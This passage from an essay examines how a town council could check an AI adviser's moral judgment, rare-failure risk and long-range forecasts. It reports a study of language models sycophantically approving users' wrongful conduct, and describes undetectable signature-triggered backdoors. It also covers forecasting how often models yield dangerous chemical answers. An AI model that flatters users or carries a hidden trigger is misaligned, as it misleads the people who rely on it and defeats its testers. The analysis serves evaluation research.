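The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows why the families' answer may not settle the matter. In one of her main examples, having a child, people who have never been parents can't fully know what it would be like for them, and becoming a parent may change what they care about. A parent who is glad of the choice is judging it by preferences that the choice helped to create. Suppose, similarly, that 80% of the families would be glad of the council's choice after living with it for thirty years, whether it chose the move to higher ground or the wall. Then a survey that finds 80% approval can't show that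 the council chose well, because it would have found the same after the other choice. Widespread regret about the move would be more informative, because the families would regret it despite having had thirty years to get used to it.

The adviser may also influence people's preferences directly. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite research suggesting that recommender systems can shape what users want instead of adapting to it. In their own trial, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model had personal information about some participants and none about others. How competent and useful participants found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had that information. A user's opinion of her adviser may therefore partly reflect how long she has been using it. This also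 weakens the kind of track record McGrath describes. A user who comes to share her AI system's moral views after months of conversation may have learned something, or may simply have got used to them.

So whether the soundness of a value judgment is hidden in principle depends on which of these views is right, and philosophers have no agreed way to settle that either.

### What partial checks can rule out

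People who disagree about all of this can still agree that some moral advice is bad. Cholbi argues that non-experts should distrust an adviser who contradicts herself, can't explain why she treats similar cases differently or can't answer basic objections. Suppose the system recommends relocation for a poor district and a higher wall for a rich one, though the costs and risks are the same, and can't point to any relevant difference between them. At least one recommendation must be wrong. Formal tests of consistency can find such contradictions automatically. But a system that always chose the option that protected property values would be consistent and could still be badly wrong. As Cholbi notes, supporters of rival theories may do equally well on tests of this kind.

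A model's moral answers can also be consistent within each of two questionnaires but much less consistent between them. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, language models from 2023, one moral questionnaire on abstract values and another on concrete cases. The models' answers were about as consistent within each questionnaire as people's answers are. But their abstract values explained only 1–10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17–38% for people. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The human figures are not very high either, so many people would also fail a strict test of this kind.

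Another check is to change the facts and see whether the advice changes. If the council tells the system that the low-lying district contains only empty warehouses, the system should stop counting the harm of breaking up a community. If it still counts that harm, it was not responding to the residents' situation. It is also a bad sign if the advice changes when only the name of the person asking changes. But a system could respond to every relevant fact and still weigh them wrongly. People also have to decide which facts are relevant, and that is partly a moral question. Before Bentham, many people would not have counted animal suffering as relevant.

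The council can also ask for reasons. Cholbi considers it a warning sign if an adviser cannot give any general account of her advice. But Jonathan Dancy holds that there are no defensible moral principles, and on his view someone could judge particular cases well without being able to explain her judgments by general rules. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI systems when the justification was bad. Checking the reasons protects people from bad arguments, but a capable system can write equally good arguments for the wall and for relocation.

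Agreement among careful judges is probably the most reassuring of these checks. Hospital ethicists largely agree, for example, that patients capable of deciding may refuse all treatment. When careful judges disagree on a question that has one right answer, some of them are wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Pierson says the boards that review medical research disagree about what counts as "minimal risk", a standard they all have to apply. But agreement can also come from a shared mistake. McGrath points out that when otherwise good people take part in a wrong practice, their participation looks like evidence that the practice is acceptable, which makes it harder for reformers to change minds. AI systems with correlated errors could also agree on a mistake.

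One could reply that ethics has only ever had consistency, reasons and the agreement of thoughtful people to rely on, and that we still rank moral judges. Most of us would ask some people and not others about a painful family decision, and it would be odd to demand from an AI system a kind of proof that no wise friend has ever given. The calibration argument may also prove too much, because it applies to our own moral judgment as well. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges McGrath's arguments, which he takes to imply that people with controversial moral views should worry a fair amount about being wrong.

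This reply is right that the checks are worth using and that an adviser who fails them deserves less trust than one who passes. But people can rank moral judges without ranking them accurately. We also know more about a friend than her arguments. We have seen how she treats people when treating them well requires a sacrifice, and she has to live among those who take her advice. Conduct doesn't prove good judgment, though. Pierson mentions studies finding that ethicists are more likely than other people to believe in giving to charity but don't give more. McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke, whose medical knowledge we don't doubt.

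### How users rate flattering advice

If philosophers can't provide the check, perhaps the people who receive the advice can. They know their own situation best, and AI companies already collect their ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Science*) tested what influences such ratings. It examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too much.

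Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the poster in every case, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. Across a wider set of questions, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

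They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or did not. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in a live chat with a model that either affirmed them or did not.

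| Effect of a flattering reply, compared with a non-flattering one | Imagined conflicts | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. They often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants thought less of a reply when told it came from an AI system and not a person, but the reply affected their judgment of the conflict just as much.

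The problem with the ratings is clear even without knowing who was in the right. Cheng and colleagues assigned the live chats at random, so the participants' conduct should have been about equally defensible in both groups, yet those whose model took their side rated it more highly. For the imagined conflicts, participants gave higher ratings to replies that contradicted the consensus of Reddit readers. That consensus is not the moral truth, and it may reflect the norms of one online community. The study also had no neutral replies for comparison, and in a small pilot of such replies, participants often took them as approval. The study measured opinions straight after the exchange, and some may have become less favourable by the next day. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, by contrast, followed people up two to three weeks later.

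More experienced raters may do better, but they still have only the text to go on. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. They compared replies to 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline, without knowing who had written each reply. They ranked the advice of GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The models' lead over the human replies widened when the raters considered long-term benefit, but the raters were predicting that benefit, since the study did not follow anyone who took the advice. Self-discipline is also an easier subject than the town's, because the person asking has usually decided what she wants.

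### Testing moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes testing how a system reaches its moral answers as well as which answers it gives. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A system that has memorised the usual answers to well-known dilemmas could perform well on those and then fail on a new case, so competence is better evidence of how a system will behave in future. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants.

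*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) both argue that existing tests may not measure the abilities that matter in practice. Test scenarios usually come with the morally important details already picked out, whereas a real adviser has to notice them among many irrelevant ones. Many tests also score a model by whether its verdict matches what people said, which rewards it for predicting opinion. MINT Lab adds that models which do well at agreeing or disagreeing with moral statements often struggle to choose between two of them, and most real decisions involve such a choice.

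Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose failures, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. Such tests could show that a system noticed the families in the low-lying district and that its advice depended on what would happen to them. But to score the weight it gave them, the testers would need an answer key. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral views differ around the world and that systems used globally need a new standard that accounts for this. Two reasonable communities might write different answer keys for the town's trade-off.

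A tester can still measure the weight, even though she can't score it. She could keep the 200 households fixed, vary the saving from relocation and see where the recommendation changes. If the system switches from the wall to relocation once the saving passes $30,000 per household, it is treating a household's place in the old neighbourhood as worth about $30,000. The council would then know which value judgment the advice contains and could replace the figure with its own.

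## How much testing would rule out a rare disaster?

Unlike a value judgment, a disaster has a clear ground truth. The slope above the town's new district either collapses or it doesn't. But the council lacks evidence about which will happen, because a tail risk (a severe harm with a very small probability) seldom shows up in ordinary testing.

The council faces two such risks. One is that the AI system occasionally fails badly, for example by dropping a zero from a cost or a flood height once in every million reports. The other is that the plan carries a small chance of catastrophe even if the system made no mistake in drawing it up. A tester can test for the first risk by running the system again as often as her resources allow. But this only produces more reports about the same slope, so assessing the second risk requires a different kind of evidence.

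### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

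p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A system that fails at that rate would still pass the test about one time in twenty. If people asked it a million questions a day, it would fail badly about 3,000 times. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show how far. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true probability is well below 1/n, the observed failure rate is almost always zero. The test then gives the same result for a risk of 1 in 10 billion as for a risk ten billion times smaller. This matters because language models in public use process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*,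 2025).

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If she misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If she can't recognise a kind of failure at all, such as an important omission, no number of clean trials can put a bound on its rate.

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Engineers met this problem long before anyone used language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines it for software that controls systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. One of its targets is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours. On average, a single copy would take 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. Even the easier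 target of one failure in a billion hours would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate with 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how failure rates fall as programmers fix bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

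Their calculations allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure drops from over a million years to 1.32 years. Testing an AI adviser that a council consults once a day this way would still require someone to decide whether each of about 400 million answers was a dangerous mistake.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that adding other evidence to testing, such as models of the system's structure and good engineering practice, can justify claims of higher reliability, but not at these levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but also states that such tests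 can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Measurement can still be useful where the target is lower. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

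Road deaths are common by comparison with these targets, at roughly one for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the report, gives the benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate produces the 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve years to cover the distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

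Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries to drive enough miles, so test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them. The number of miles is finite, however, and a large enough fleet will eventually drive them, so the risk is hidden only temporarily. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) observes that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars are on the roads, where other people are exposed to the still unknown risk.

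### When use differs from the test

All of these figures assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. The software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini names this assumption in his defense of the RAND calculation, quoted in Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). For a car, it means that the environment and the pattern of driving don't change.

Even a small departure from the assumption that users' questions resemble those in the test can limit how far more testing lowers the bound on the failure rate. Suppose 99% of users' questions resemble those in the test and 1% are of a new kind. After 1,000 clean trials on the familiar kind, the bound on the overall failure rate is about 1.3%, made up of 0.3% for the familiar questions and the full 1% for the new ones, since the system might fail on all of them. After a million clean trials on the familiar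 kind, the bound would still be about 1%.

New kinds of question are likely. As Jones, Tong and colleagues note, people may put a model to new uses once they see what it can do, and attackers adapt their questions to the model. Strictly speaking, a new version of the model also restarts the count, because the clean record belongs to the old one. A developer who releases a new version every few months would need grounds other than the old record to argue that the two versions are similar enough for that record to count.

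### After a disaster

Suppose the AI system puts the chance of a flood in the new district at 1 in 10,000 a year, while a local engineer puts it at 1 in 100. As with the landslide risk, the council would learn almost nothing from a first year without a flood, but we might expect a flood to resolve the disagreement.

The flood is strong evidence for the engineer's estimate because it is a hundred times more likely if the engineer is right. A council that had thought the two estimates equally credible should now be 99% confident in the engineer's. But if decades of tide records had given it good reason to think the system's estimate a thousand times more credible, it should still favour that estimate by ten to one and conclude that the town was unlucky. The same flood can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what the council believed beforehand, and the town can't repeat the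 year to learn more.

Judging a forecast from a single flood is even less reliable when people learn about floods from the news. If 10,000 towns are each correctly given a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding each year, about one will flood in an average year, and the newspapers will report on that town. Someone who reads only about that town will think its forecast was far too low.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* names the two probabilities involved. The aleatory probability is the chance of an event in the world, such as how often this shore floods, and generally nobody knows it. The epistemic probability is what an assessor can justify believing from the evidence. A flood changes the epistemic probability, which is all the council has to go on when a town adopts a plan only once.

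### How hidden risk imitates skill

A council might rely instead on the adviser's record over many plans. That record is a poor guide if the plans succeed in most years and fail catastrophically in a few, as economists have shown for hedge fund managers (hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that often keep their strategies secret).

*Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a fictional manager called Oz, who has no talent for investment and raises $100 million. He picks an event that the market prices at a 10% chance, such as a severe hurricane hitting Florida, and for $11 million sells options that oblige him to pay out $110 million if it happens. He puts $110 million into government bonds at 4% interest, which leaves $1 million for computers and staff. In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, the fund makes 15.4% before expenses, and Oz nets over $3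 million in fees. If the event happens, the investors lose nearly everything. If he repeats this every year, his chance of getting through five years without ruin is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Suppose investors are choosing among 100 skilled managers, who never have a bad year, and 1,000 imitators like Oz. After five years, about 690 managers have had no bad year, and only 100 of them are skilled.

An imitator can use the same trick to copy any record. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that a manager without skill can multiply a fund by any factor x, relative to an ordinary investment, with probability at least 1/x. If the options sell at fair prices, his gains when he survives exactly offset his losses when he is ruined, so on average he adds nothing. He has a 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, chance of matching a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 10% every year for ten years. His investors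 face the same risk whether he is a fraud or sincerely believes that he has outsmarted the market.

Delaying an imitator's bonus doesn't deter him much, because the bonus grows as fast as his chance of collecting it shrinks. Penalties don't solve the problem either. Enforcing them requires managers to set aside money that a skilled manager could have invested at a profit. Foster and Young show that any penalty large enough to keep out the imitators keeps out the skilled managers too. They conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010) that no payment scheme can separate the two groups by their returns alone. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* also treats rare, very large losses as especially useful for passing off luck as skill.

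They propose that managers reveal their positions and strategies. An investor who could see the options Oz had sold would understand the risk on the first day. The same applies to an AI adviser that tends to recommend cheap sea walls, which save money every year until one fails. Its record would look excellent for a long time, whether or not anyone had designed the adviser to behave that way. The council would learn more from studying one of the walls than from the record.

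### Forecasting from near-failures

If failures are too rare to count, a tester can look for cases that came close. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this using how often a model would show the unwanted behaviour if asked the same query repeatedly, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison gas 999 times out of 1,000. An ordinary test would ask once and almost certainly record a pass, but the elicitation probability of 0.1% shows how near the model is to failing.

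They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries should reach 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. Their method fits such a curve to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger sets.

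In experiments on Claude models from 2024, researchers used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a wider set of tests, their method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

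A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds no failures. But the largest jump the study checked was a factor of a thousand, and going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, which nobody can confirm without running the billion queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the forecasts don't cover new kinds of use. Finally, the method needs near-failures, and a model that behaves perfectly until it meets one exact phrase produces none on other queries.

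Unlike most methods of testing an AI system, this one has an equivalent for testing the plan. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Small slips on the slope after heavy rain could similarly be used to estimate the risk of a large landslide, provided that large and small landslides there have the same causes.

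### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Another approach uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of waiting for an input that triggers the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a model will choose a particular next word when that happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

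The method estimates the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a large set of typical activations and scores each by how close the target word is to being the model's first choice. It keeps those above a threshold, copies them with small random changes, raises the threshold and repeats until the target word is the first choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the method arrives at an estimate of one in a billion without sampling a billion inputs.

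Earlier researchers had run the same models on about four billion random inputs, which made it possible to check the results. Methods that search for inputs directly often gave estimates of zero for the rarest words, which is the worst answer for anyone worried about safety. A method based on activations tended to estimate too high. The new method was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some of its estimates were far too low. A safety auditor might sensibly prefer the activation-based method, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed disaster.

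The models in this study had only one, two or four layers and were tiny compared with any system a council would consult. The target was also a single word, whereas a dangerous recommendation can take thousands of forms. Parulekar and Liu describe a related 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that handles whole answers to a fixed question. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers common, then weights each answer to correct for how much the alteration raised its probability. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for harmful answers to appear unaided. But nobody has the billions of test runs needed to check such an estimate for a large model and a risk of one in a billion.

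### Engineering models and proof

An engineer would start with what could make the slope fail. She can drill for soil samples, measure the water pressure and calculate how much rain would bring the hillside down. She can then use rainfall records to estimate how often to expect that much rain. Such evidence is the main reason to doubt that the plan's risk is hidden in principle.

The main weakness is that her model may be wrong. Suppose it gives a landslide risk of 1 in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that she has missed something, such as an old mine under the hill, that makes the risk 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 90,000, eleven times her figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More precise calculations within the model would hardly change it. To bring the figure down, the council needs evidence about the model, such as its past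 performance on hillsides that did and did not collapse.

A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, so it doesn't depend on sampling. But someone has to write the specification in mathematical terms, and nobody has a mathematical definition of catastrophic advice. Proof is more promising for a small program that guards a larger system. For example, if an AI system operates the town's flood gates, a short program could override any setting that would let the water rise above a fixed mark, and the specification for that program would fit on one line.

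Littlewood and Rushby's approach shows how to combine the two. Disaster strikes only if the AI system fails and the guard fails on the same occasion, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(AI system fails) × P(guard contains a flaw)

If 30,000 clean tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for the AI system, and careful reviewers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of any flaw in the guard, the combined risk is at most about 1 in 10 million. It would take 30 million clean tests to show this by testing the pair directly.

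You usually can't multiply the failure rates of two programs in this way, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could rule that out at such low rates. The formula avoids the problem by using the chance that the guard contains any flaw at all. Any flaw was there from the time the programmers wrote the guard, whichever input arrives, and a flawless guard never fails, however hard the input. But the 1 in 1,000 is still the reviewers' judgment, and it has to include the possibility that they put the mark at the wrong height. The method also helps little with the advice to relocate the district, since no short program can recognise a bad relocation plan.

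### Flaws that no efficient test can find

The flaws discussed so far have been accidents, but someone who wants a system to fail can hide a flaw much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, studies backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger at will.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a string of characters that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest developer takes a normal model and adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input. The altered model gives whatever answer the attacker wants when it finds one, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only put questions to the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient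 method can do that. The rule of three doesn't help, because a million clean trials would show only that the flaw almost never appears by chance, while an attacker with the key can trigger it at will.

The paper also describes a second kind of backdoor, which even a tester with the complete model and its training data could not detect efficiently. It applies to certain training methods that rely on random numbers, and the attacker only needs to tamper with those numbers. The result covers specific methods for training classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a flaw equally well in a large language model.

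Later work has looked at the limits of the impossibility result. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues is about removing backdoors without first detecting them, which would make the failure to detect them matter less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) concerns attackers who plant a backdoor by slipping corrupted examples into the training data. As its title indicates, it separates these backdoors from cryptographic ones, so the result may not apply to an attacker who can tamper only with the data.

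Even a cryptographic backdoor can be found in principle, because a judge with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked. But a 256-bit signature has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any real tester to try.

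## Can wise long-range strategy be told apart from luck?

Even if no disaster ever strikes the coastal town, the council may not know whether it chose well, because the best choice at the time can still turn out worse than the alternative. If relocation had a 60% chance of turning out better than the higher wall, it was the wise choice, even though it had a 40% chance of turning out worse.

One result is therefore weak evidence about an adviser's skill. Suppose the council thinks its adviser is equally likely to be skilled, and right 60% of the time, or unskilled, and right 50% of the time. One success should raise its confidence that the adviser is skilled from 50% to only about 55%. This assumes the council can recognise a success, even though it never saw how the wall would have done.

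### How many decisions it takes

A longer record tells us more, and we can calculate roughly how long it has to be. Suppose we want a test that a coin would pass only 5% of the time and that an adviser who is right 60% of the time would pass 80% of the time. The number of independent decisions we need is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 152

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula divides by the adviser's edge over the coin and squares the result, so halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. An adviser who is right 55% of the time would need more than 600 decisions to show an edge, and one who is right 70% of the time would need about 37.

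A mayor who makes five major strategic decisions a year would need thirty years to make 150. Judging her after only 20 doesn't work well, because she would have to be right at least 15 times to pass the 5% test. If she is right 60% of the time, she has about a one in eight chance of doing that.

The decisions also have to be independent, which strategic decisions rarely are. If the mayor builds a port, a rail link and an industrial estate, and all of them can succeed only if trade grows, she has made something close to a single bet. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, 150 decisions provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more decisions would never provide more than the equivalent of ten independent ones. Other people's choices add more noise, since the port might fail because a rival town built a bigger one in response, or succeed because the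 mayor's successor changed the plan.

An AI system could advise a thousand towns at once, so there would be plenty of decisions to evaluate. But the towns would share the same rising sea and much the same economy, so their results would be correlated. The results would also take decades to arrive. By then the developer would probably have replaced the system several times, and the conditions that made its advice good or bad might no longer hold.

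### Long-range forecasts that have come due

A strategy depends on forecasts, which are easier to score than the strategy itself. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Subject specialists and well-educated generalists had estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and how likely particular borders were to change.

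| Average probability given, 25 years ahead | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that became declared nuclear powers | 72% | 52% |
| Countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Borders that changed | 37% | 41% |
| Borders that did not | 14% | 14% |

The nuclear specialists did better than the generalists. They also beat a simple rule that gave every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The border specialists beat the equivalent rule for borders but didn't beat the generalists. So some people can forecast some questions 25 years ahead, but knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee that ability.

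The evidence is thin. Only four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. The researchers deliberately picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war. On average, the nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the generalists gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but the same forecasts would have scored worse than the generalists' if a war had broken out. The absence of war also doesn't show which group was closer to the true risk, because even a 5% risk every year would leave a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. The researchers consider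 this the deepest shortcoming of their study, since there is only one run of history to score against.

A forecaster can score well despite bad reasoning. In one example, a forecaster in 1997 thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving the next ten years and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. Another thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. Both forecast an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea, so they always get the same score on that question. But a government that believed the first forecaster would prepare for a collapse, while one that believed the second would prepare to live with the regime.

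Forecasts for different periods can be checked against each other before the outcome is known. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of something happening within five years implies a 19% chance within ten years and a 41% chance within 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the figures implied by a constant risk. A council could run the same check on an AI system's forecasts the day it received them, although perfectly consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

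Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed older forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Some were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but were hard to check because nobody had kept the right figures. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

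These are mostly failures of record-keeping, so they hide the quality only for now. The council could ask its AI system for numerical forecasts with dates and named data sources, and file them where a later council will find them. It should also keep the probability of each intermediate step, so that someone can see which part of the reasoning failed.

Arguing about the forecasts doesn't seem to be a good substitute for waiting. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists chosen for their forecasting ability) debated threats to humanity's survival for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

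### When experience teaches skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one stressing the errors of intuition and the other its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that how far to trust an expert's intuition depends on the predictability of her environment and her opportunity to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

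People can develop reliable intuition even when luck affects their results. In poker, a good move reliably improves a player's chances, and she can play thousands of hands. A town planner may see only a few of her plans run their course. There may well be regularities in how towns cope with rising seas, but she has little chance to learn them from her own results, so a council has little reason to trust her intuition about a thirty-year plan. Explicit analysis doesn't need the same kind of practice, since an engineer can calculate the load on a wall without having watched hundreds of walls fail.

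An AI system can read about far more plans than any planner will see, but most of these accounts come from people who already knew how the plans had turned out, and knowing the result changes how people judge a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions under uncertainty, including medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result shouldn't have affected their assessment. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when things had turned out well. Those whom the researchers asked thought they shouldn't consider the outcome, but they did anyway.

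An outcome can be useful evidence when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, because a good result makes it more likely that she had good information. That reason didn't apply in these studies. The council could reduce the bias by recording the system's reasons and odds at the start and later showing them to reviewers who don't know what happened.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

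Suppose 90 out of 100 analysts are careful, and each has a 2% chance of predicting a crash in the year it comes. The other ten ignore the evidence, and each predicts a crash at random in three years out of ten. When a crash comes, we would expect about two careful analysts and three reckless ones to have predicted it, so more than half of those who were right would be reckless. Besides the risk that a good record conceals a rare disaster, a council that picks its AI system because it foresaw the last big surprise could be choosing a reckless forecaster. The council would need to look at all of the system's forecasts, including the crashes it predicted that never came.

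### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Even if the council scores every forecast and can wait as long as necessary, a forecaster who knows the test in advance could pass without knowing anything about the subject. Several theorems show that this is possible for a large class of tests.

The papers usually describe a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob, who claims to know the probabilities that govern a series of events, such as whether a shore floods each year. A *theory* gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. A *test* is a rule, fixed in advance, that passes or fails Bob based on his forecasts and the actual events. A *finite* test uses only the forecasts and events from a fixed number of periods. Alice doesn't want to fail real experts, so she requires that anyone who reports the true theory pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true theory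 is. With ε = 0.05, an honest expert passes at least 95% of the time.

A test is *manipulable* if Bob can pick a theory at random in a way that makes him very likely to pass, whatever process produces the events. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a short proof that every finite test that passes honest experts is manipulable. Bob can bring his chance of passing as close as he likes to 1 − ε, the chance Alice guarantees to a real expert.

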